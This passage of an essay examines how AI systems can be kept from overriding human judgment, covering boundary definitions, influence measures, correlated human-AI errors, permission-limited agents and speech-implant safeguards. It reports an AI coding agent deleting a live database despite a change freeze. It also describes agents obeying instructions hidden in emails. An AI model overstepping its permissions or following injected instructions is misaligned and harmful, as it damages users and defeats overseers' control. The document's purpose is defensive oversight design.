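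Dalrymple's most ambitious aim is to prevent AI systems from excluding humans from cooperation. An AI that could predict a person in complete detail might treat them as part of the environment rather than as someone to negotiate with. Dalrymple suggests using boundaries to identify humans and then requiring the AI to treat them as players, however predictable they are. Neural recordings make this more relevant, because exfiltration gives an AI data that would make its user easier to predict.

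### Finding the boundary

All these proposals assume that an AI can locate a person's boundary. Scott Garrabrant, replying to Critch, doubted that the boundary divides neatly into actions and perceptions, since some features may be controlled jointly by the interior and the environment, and others by neither. He suggested letting the two parts overlap, with the active part containing all the information that flows from the interior and the perceptive part all that flows from the environment. Critch proposed assigning each feature to whichever side controls it more, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors.

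A strict division between the user and the AI works poorly when they share control. Suppose the user's signal and the AI's estimate jointly move a cursor and are equally strong. Critch's method makes the cursor part of the user's actions if the user's share is 51%, but one of the user's perceptions if it is 49%, although the user would hardly notice the difference. Garrabrant's overlapping parts describe the cursor better, but they make it less clear what infiltration should measure.

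In *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), Garrabrant distinguishes a boundary, which sorts objects into inside and outside, from a frame, which splits the possible states of the world into the agent's part and the environment's part. He prefers frames as the more general idea, noting that every boundary can be rewritten as a frame but not every frame can be rewritten as a boundary. A frame might suit a speech implant, since it could separate the sentence a user intends from everything else without deciding whether each wire belongs to the user.

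Moving agents cause a different problem. Critch's boundary is an approximate, directed version of a Markov blanket, the set of variables that some philosophers have used to look for the edge of the mind. In *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, Abram Demski (2023) presents an argument against using these blankets to define agents, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose a physical model has one variable for each small region of space at each moment, and a woman will leave a room by the left or right door, depending on who calls her. The modeler must choose a fixed set of variables as the blanket without using the outcome. A blanket that encloses both doorways will include one she never enters, while a blanket that encloses neither will leave her out as she goes through. A model with a variable for "the woman, wherever she is" avoids the problem, but the modeler must already be able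 to identify her to build it.

John Wentworth replied that the argument rules out only blankets made of fixed nodes in a causal graph. A modeler can define variables such as the temperature of her skin, which keep their meaning wherever she goes. Demski accepted the point enough to add an exception to his title. He still worried that variables not tied to the causal graph may not show which influences are inputs and which are outputs, a distinction Critch needs. Another commenter noted that Critch already lets the boundary depend on the state of the world, so it can move. The objection therefore doesn't refute Critch's definition, but it does mean that somebody has to supply the rule for tracking a person as she moves.

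*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm designed to learn from data how to label each small element of a system as object, boundary or environment. The labels can change from moment to moment. In simulations, the algorithm followed a flame along a burning fuse and picked out the nucleus and membrane of an artificial cell.

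The algorithm also found more than one reasonable way to label Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball swinging in at one end knocks a ball out at the other. In some runs, it labeled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment, with a boundary that appeared only during collisions. In others, it labeled the still balls as the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Beck and Ramstead choose the solution that gives the simplest description of the whole system, and they do not claim that its labels have any deeper significance. *Design, Cups, and Blankets. A Free-Energy-Principle-Based Approach to Product Design* (2026) notes that the algorithm receives no guidance about what the boundary should mean or do. The simplest description of a person with an implant might well place the implant inside the person's boundary,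 whether or not the person wanted it there.

Gunnar Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised agent discovery*, looked for agents in simulated data without specifying in advance which variables belonged to which agent. His program groups variables that share information, then tests whether each group is nearly independent of the rest once its inputs and outputs are known. It allows a small information leak, because an agent with a perfect Markov blanket could learn nothing. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, also treats separation as a matter of degree, assigning each point in space a value between 0 and 1.

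Zarncke found that the program quickly merged agents that interacted or shared resources. It also counted several separate solar panels as a single agent because they all responded to the sun in the same way. These were very simple machines, but the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect people this way, because a user and a decoder that constantly adapt to each other are the sort of pair that such a program would combine. If it drew one boundary around both, the AI's influence on the person would become internal to the new agent. There would then be no infiltration to measure, so the most tightly merged pair could get the best score.

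Zarncke's method also needs detailed data about what goes on inside each agent, which nobody has for people. He thinks it may be more useful for AI systems, whose internals researchers can often inspect. None of these programs has yet found the boundary of a real person working with an AI.

### Testing and limiting the flow of influence

Once someone has chosen a boundary, experiments can measure what crosses it. Correlation alone can mislead, since a doctor and an AI reading the same scans will often agree without influencing each other. Critch's formula avoids this problem in theory by accounting for the complete state of the world, but a real experiment will always omit something.

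In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) measure influence across a boundary by flipping a bit on one side at random and calculating how much information the response on the other side carries about the flip. Because the flip is random, a shared cause can't explain a link between it and the response. They tried this on 2,000 pairs of rules for cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update according to their neighbors. One stretch of cells was the agent and the rest was its environment.

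LuValle and colleagues also proved that the amount of information can't show whether an influence helps. They constructed controllers with identical information profiles and opposite results. Similarly, a thermostat with its wires crossed responds to the temperature as reliably as a working one, but heats the room when it is already hot. An implant that calms its user during a panic attack and one that triggers the attack could have the same infiltration.

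They also warn that averages can mislead. If a system sends influence only outward in half of all situations and only inward in the other half, their summary score for two-way exchange, which is calculated from the averages, comes out at 1, although no single situation involves any exchange. An implant that only recorded by day and only stimulated at night could therefore appear to support two-way exchange.

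A designer who can't tell good influence from bad might still limit the total. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves a theorem about an agent whose actions A and observations O are related only through an interface. If the full record of what passes through the interface contains at most b bits, then

influence of A on O + influence of O on A = I(A; O) ≤ b

A person's actions and observations share one limit on influence through the interface. An interface that carries 10 bits per second allows at most 36,000 bits of influence in an hour. If the person's actions use 30,000 of those, only 6,000 remain for observations to change what the person does. Unlike infiltration, this limit also covers persuasion, since words on a screen must pass through the interface too.

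The theorem holds only if the interface is the sole connection between the AI and the user. An AI that can also reach the user through a phone, a colleague or a news feed has a larger budget than the designer counted. A small budget does not guarantee safety either, because even a short message can do serious harm, as when a tired user approves an unread plan with a single bit.

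## Building interfaces that keep human judgment separate

A human check on an AI's plan is useful only if the person catches some of the AI's mistakes. A tired user who approves the plan without reading it catches none, and a user who does read it is unlikely to catch any if the user and the AI tend to go wrong in the same cases. The main argument for keeping human judgment separate from an AI's is that their errors must be at least partly independent for the check to help.

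### How shared errors weaken a check

Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and a person who checks its answers misjudges 20% of them. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the person misses a fifth of the AI's mistakes, and 2% of all cases end in an undetected error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, undetected errors rise to 8% of all cases.

With p for the AI's error rate, q for the person's and ρ for the correlation between them,

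undetected errors = pq + ρ √( p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) )

The first term, 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, is the probability that both would err if their errors were independent. The second, 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06, is the covariance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses the general form of this sum, the product of two error rates plus the covariance of the errors, to analyze AI models that write software and then check it for flaws.

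| Correlation between errors | Cases with an undetected error | Share of the AI's errors that the person catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.41 | 6.9% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 9.2% | 8% |
| 0.67 | 10% | None |

The person is right 80% of the time in every row, so a reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many of the AI's errors they will catch.

Two of the correlations in the table were measured in a real study. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on questions such as whether an AI was lying or had planned something unsafe. People's errors correlated at 0.41 with those of an AI model, while the errors of two AI models from different companies correlated at 0.60. A person was therefore a more independent second judge than another AI, though far from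 fully independent.

Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because some cases are hard for both people and AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of breast scans, where growths that radiologists find difficult to diagnose are also difficult for AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models also make correlated errors when forecasting, and that prompting the models to think differently from people did not reliably fix this.

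The interface can add to the overlap. Shi and colleagues gave some people AI help, either three suggested answers with reasons or a version of the task split into smaller steps. On questions the AI got wrong, committees of three were right about 37% of the time without help and 21% or 22% with it. Their accuracy over all questions hardly changed, so anyone tracking only overall accuracy would have missed the loss. The comparison was observational, so the help may not have caused the whole drop.

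*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a more controlled experiment that supports the same conclusion. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. They therefore caught about a fifth of the errors, as in the row for a correlation of 0.5. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

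People may also read too much into an AI's agreement with them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats that agreement as independent confirmation when both have relied on largely the same information. This person counts the same evidence twice and becomes too confident.

### Restricting what the AI can read and change

The most basic restriction on a neural interface is to make it read-only. This prevents an AI, a company or an intruder from using the device to alter the user's mood or judgment, but it also rules out some useful devices. In 2021, Flesher and colleagues reported that when electrodes in his brain gave a man with paralysis a sense of touch, his median time for a set of grasping tasks with a robot arm he controlled fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds.

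A read-only link does not prevent persuasion, and it may not stay read-only. If the device has a stimulation circuit that only software keeps off, an update could turn it on, so the safer design leaves the circuit out.

Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the permissions it needs for its task. On most computers, though, a program normally runs with all of its user's permissions, so a card game may be able to read the user's email. Mark Miller, whose work influenced the research on boundaries, helped develop an alternative called object-capability security. In this approach, a program can affect something only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it, and the reference itself grants permission. An agent that holds only a reference to a calendar cannot touch a bank account, even if someone persuades it to try. The owner can also hand out weaker references, such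 as one that allows reading but not editing, or one that expires after an hour.

Telling an AI agent not to do something gives much less protection than withholding the permission it would need to do it. In a 2025 incident that Ghanem describes, an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. The vendor responded by separating test data from live data, improving its ability to undo changes and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

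Capabilities also help when someone tricks a program into misusing its authority. In 1988, Norman Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory. A user who lacked that permission told it to save some output there under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. An AI agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email makes the same kind of mistake. If each request came with its own permissions, the agent would have no extra authority to misuse.

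The drawback is that somebody has to decide on the permissions. A request like "sort out my trip" could require a calendar, a credit card and a passport number, and if an agent asks for each one separately, its user will get used to clicking yes. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can both read private messages and post in public can leak the messages.

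Processing brain signals on the user's own device keeps the raw recordings off a company's servers, so the company can't reanalyze them later with better software, and the user depends less on neural-data law. But the decoder has to run on a smaller computer, perhaps with a weaker language model, and engineers get less data for improving it. If the user sends a decoded sentence to an online agent, the agent's provider still receives that sentence. A malicious software update could also start uploading the recordings.

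### A signal that opens the channel

Someone with a speech implant also needs to be able to think in words without the device saying them aloud. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (*Cell*, 2025), Kunz, Krasa and colleagues studied how serious this problem is and tested two safeguards.

The four participants had electrodes in the motor cortex. Three had ALS, including Harrell, and the fourth had had a stroke. When they imagined saying words, their neurons fired in much the same patterns as when they tried to speak, but more weakly. Three used a decoder that turned imagined sentences into text in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, it got 14% to 33% of the words wrong, depending on the person. For the two who tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, the error rate was 26% to 54%. The participants preferred imagining speech to attempting it because it took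 less effort.

The researchers then looked for words they had not asked the participants to imagine. One woman, T12, had to remember a series of three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions. The researchers could decode the arrows from her speech area while she waited, and the effect was stronger when she memorized them as words than as a picture. In another task, two participants silently counted colored shapes on a screen. A decoder limited to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as they counted.

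Less structured thoughts were much harder to decode. When participants thought about a favorite movie quote, for example, the decoder's output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues did not publish this output, partly to protect the participants' privacy. The study is good evidence that fragments of silent counting and rehearsal can leak, but the decoder did not transcribe anyone's private thoughts.

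The leak affects ordinary speech implants too, because a decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined speech at better than chance. In the first safeguard, engineers also train the decoder on imagined speech labeled as silence, so that it learns to ignore it. This is possible because the brain activity also contains a separate signal of whether the person is trying to speak. On recorded data, a decoder trained this way produced almost no unwanted output and decoded attempted speech about as well as before. Kunz and colleagues had not yet tried the method with someone using the implant live.

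The second safeguard is for people who want to communicate by imagined speech. The decoder produces no output until it detects an imagined password, "chittychittybangbang". T12 tested it live on 80 sentences, half of them with the password, and the system responded correctly on 79.

Stanford Medicine (2025) quotes the researchers as calling both methods "extremely effective". For the password, that fairly describes one person's results in one session. But the test of whether the channel stayed closed used only 40 sentences, and a user might have many more stretches of inner speech in a day. After the password opened the system, it got 43% of the words wrong with a vocabulary of only 50 words, compared with 24% in T12's earlier test without a password.

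Even with a password, the decoder has to process every signal it receives to recognize that password, just as a smart speaker has to process all the sound it picks up to detect its name. The password prevents accidental output, but privacy from the manufacturer depends on where the processing happens and what the device stores.

### Confirmations and labels

Asking the user to confirm an action can stop a decoding error or an agent's misunderstanding before it does harm. Confirming takes a few seconds and, for someone with an implant, some effort. People also stop reading requests they see often. In a 2015 brain-imaging study, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues found that visual processing of a security warning dropped sharply by the second time people saw it. A system that asks for confirmation only before serious or irreversible actions is more likely to get a considered answer.

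If the agent writes the confirmation message, any misunderstanding it has can carry over into the summary, which will still look consistent. The bank's software or the email program should instead show what will happen, using the recipient and amount from the pending transaction.

Labels can show which parts of a message came from the user and which from an AI. Piumsomboon proposes badges of this kind for augmented-reality headsets. In one of his examples, an emergency doctor sees an AI's prognosis marked separately from a colleague's. In another, a firefighter can tell which information a dispatcher has confirmed and which an AI has inferred. The badges could help both of them avoid mistaking an AI's guess for independent confirmation.

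With a speech implant, the division is less clear, because the user's signals and the language model jointly determine every word. Labeling a whole word "user" or "AI" would often be misleading, so the label could instead show how much each contributed. For example, the signals of the man who tried to say "no" favored that word by 3 to 2, while the language model favored "yes" by 9 to 1. In bits, his signals contributed log₂ 1.5, or about 0.6, toward "no", and the model contributed log₂ 9, or about 3.2, toward "yes". A screen could mark that "yes" as coming mostly from the model.

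Labels take up attention, and a listener who sees them may start to discount everything the user says, so the user should be able to see them without having to show them to others. Copying a message into another program also usually removes the labels.

### Making people decide first

If seeing an AI's answer makes people repeat its mistakes, an obvious remedy is to have them record their own judgment first. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes users think before they can accept a suggestion.

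In the best-known trial, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others saw the advice only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

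| | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it picked the wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. People did better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right, presumably because they rejected some good advice. They were still much worse at catching the AI's mistakes than people who had never seen its advice. No forcing design was significantly better than the others, so the trial does not show that deciding first beats a simple delay.

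Users rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64) but were not significantly less willing to use them. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. People who don't, and who may need the most help, showed no significant improvement.

Later results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. According to the abstract, the assumptions exercise reduced over-reliance the most. It did significantly better than the what-if exercise, but not significantly better than no exercise. After adjustment for differences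 between participants, people who did the assumptions exercise had lower odds of judging the AI's work correctly than people who did no exercise. Mental workload was similar in all four groups. Users found the what-if exercise more helpful, though it had the highest rate of over-reliance.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgments of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Extra time doesn't guarantee better judgment either. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people took much longer in some conditions but were not consistently more accurate.

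Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, propose a stronger intervention called "scaffolded cognitive friction". Several AI agents would present conflicting arguments, with one acting as devil's advocate, and the user would have to decide between them. The paper does not test this on users. Its data come from a computer classification of 1,223 research papers by topic, and it proposes measuring mental effort through eye movements, pupil size and brain activity. The idea is plausible, but if all the agents run on similar models, they could leave out the same important fact.

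A gentler option is for the AI to show people evidence without its verdict. Shi and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues in which fact-checkers relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results without its conclusion. People keep much of the benefit of the AI's searching, though the AI still chooses which evidence they see.

### The case against friction

People who favor integration can reply that friction wastes much of what AI offers. Users who must think through every question before seeing an answer save little work, and they will probably turn the feature off if they can.

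Speed makes the objection stronger. If an agent takes 500 actions a day and each check takes 20 seconds, the checks take nearly three hours. Ghanem expects organizations to remove human approval from fast systems because it becomes a bottleneck. Even if they keep it, the person may approve everything without looking.

Human checks also catch fewer mistakes as AI improves. If a person errs in 20% of cases, independently of the AI, 100 checks catch eight mistakes on average when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but fewer than one when it is wrong 1% of the time. At that lower rate, a correlation of 0.2 between the person's errors and the AI's is enough for the person to miss virtually all of the AI's mistakes.

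Having two separate judgments helps only if someone knows which to believe when they differ. In Shi and colleagues' study, picking the right answer whenever either the people or the AI had it would have raised accuracy from 65.3% for the AI alone to 78.0%. But even the best-scoring methods they tried for choosing between the two did slightly worse, on average, than always using whichever was better overall. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined human and AI judgments according to how confident each was and gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions in that study.

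These are good reasons not to have a person check every action, but weaker reasons to remove people from the few actions where a mistake would do serious harm. Catching one such mistake can justify hundreds of checks that find nothing. Disagreement is also useful even without a rule for settling it, because the system can stop and ask for more information.

Ghanem proposes addressing the speed problem by having people set limits in advance. Within those limits, an agent can act at full speed if its actions can be undone within an acceptable time, and someone reviews a record afterward. Actions outside the limits either require approval or are unavailable to the agent. People then have fewer decisions to make and more time for each. Occasionally working without the AI would also help them keep the skills they need to check its work.

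An integrated system can adopt all of this. A person could write a report sentence by sentence with an AI, then have a colleague who has not seen the AI's reasoning check the conclusion. The argument from independent errors supports protecting only the judgment that serves as the check, so people can work as closely with AI as they like on everything else.

### Sending money through an implant

A woman with ALS who uses a speech implant might want an AI agent to send her brother fifteen dollars. Neuralink's prototype, in which a silent phrase starts a Grok agent, already has the first parts of such a system. The main dangers are that the decoder outputs "fifty" instead of "fifteen", the agent pays the wrong person, a stray thought starts a payment, and someone else manipulates the agent.

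Her implant is read-only, and a computer beside her decodes the signals. She opens the channel by imagining a password, so thinking about what she owes her brother does not start a payment. The agent receives only the decoded request and permission to prepare payments from one account to people on a saved list. If an invoice in her inbox contains hidden instructions to pay a stranger, the agent cannot follow them, because it has no permission to add a recipient.

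For a larger payment, she enters the amount a second time before the agent's version appears. If she repeats it through the implant, the decoder may confuse the same two words again. An eye tracker, which she can use as long as she controls her eye movements, would make different mistakes. Suppose the decoder gets the amount wrong 5.8% of the time, Neuralink's reported error rate for words, and the eye tracker gets it wrong 2% of the time. If these errors are independent, both are wrong in about 0.12% of payments, or one in 860. A wrong payment would go through only if both produced the same wrong amount. However, the two entries would differ in about 7.6% of payments, and she would then have to start again.

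The bank's software then displays the recipient and the amount, marks anything the agent filled in, such as the account or the payment reference, and asks her to confirm the payment with her eyes. Going through every step for every payment would be exhausting, so the checks should depend on what she could lose.

| Payment | What the agent can do | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 to a saved recipient, within a daily limit | Send it after a one-hour delay | Makes the request; can cancel during the hour |
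| A larger amount to a saved recipient | Prepare it | Enters the amount again by eye and confirms |
| Any amount to a new recipient | Prepare it | Enters the name and amount by eye, confirms, and can cancel for a day |

Under these rules, mistaking "fifteen" for "fifty" could cost her $35 if she didn't notice within the hour. She might accept that risk so that she can pay for small things with one sentence.

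None of these steps would reliably protect her from a fraudster who convinced her that her brother needed money urgently. She would open the channel, enter the same amount twice and confirm it, because she would want to pay. Critch's measure of infiltration would miss the deception too. The day's delay would at least give her time to call her brother. Requiring a relative's approval would stop more fraud, but it would also give the relative control over her money, which many disabled people have good reason to refuse. She could choose to require approval for large payments, and she should be able to drop that requirement later.

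She should set the limits herself, through whichever channel is most reliable for her, and the agent should have no permission to raise them. If it could, one misheard sentence or well-written email could remove every other protection.
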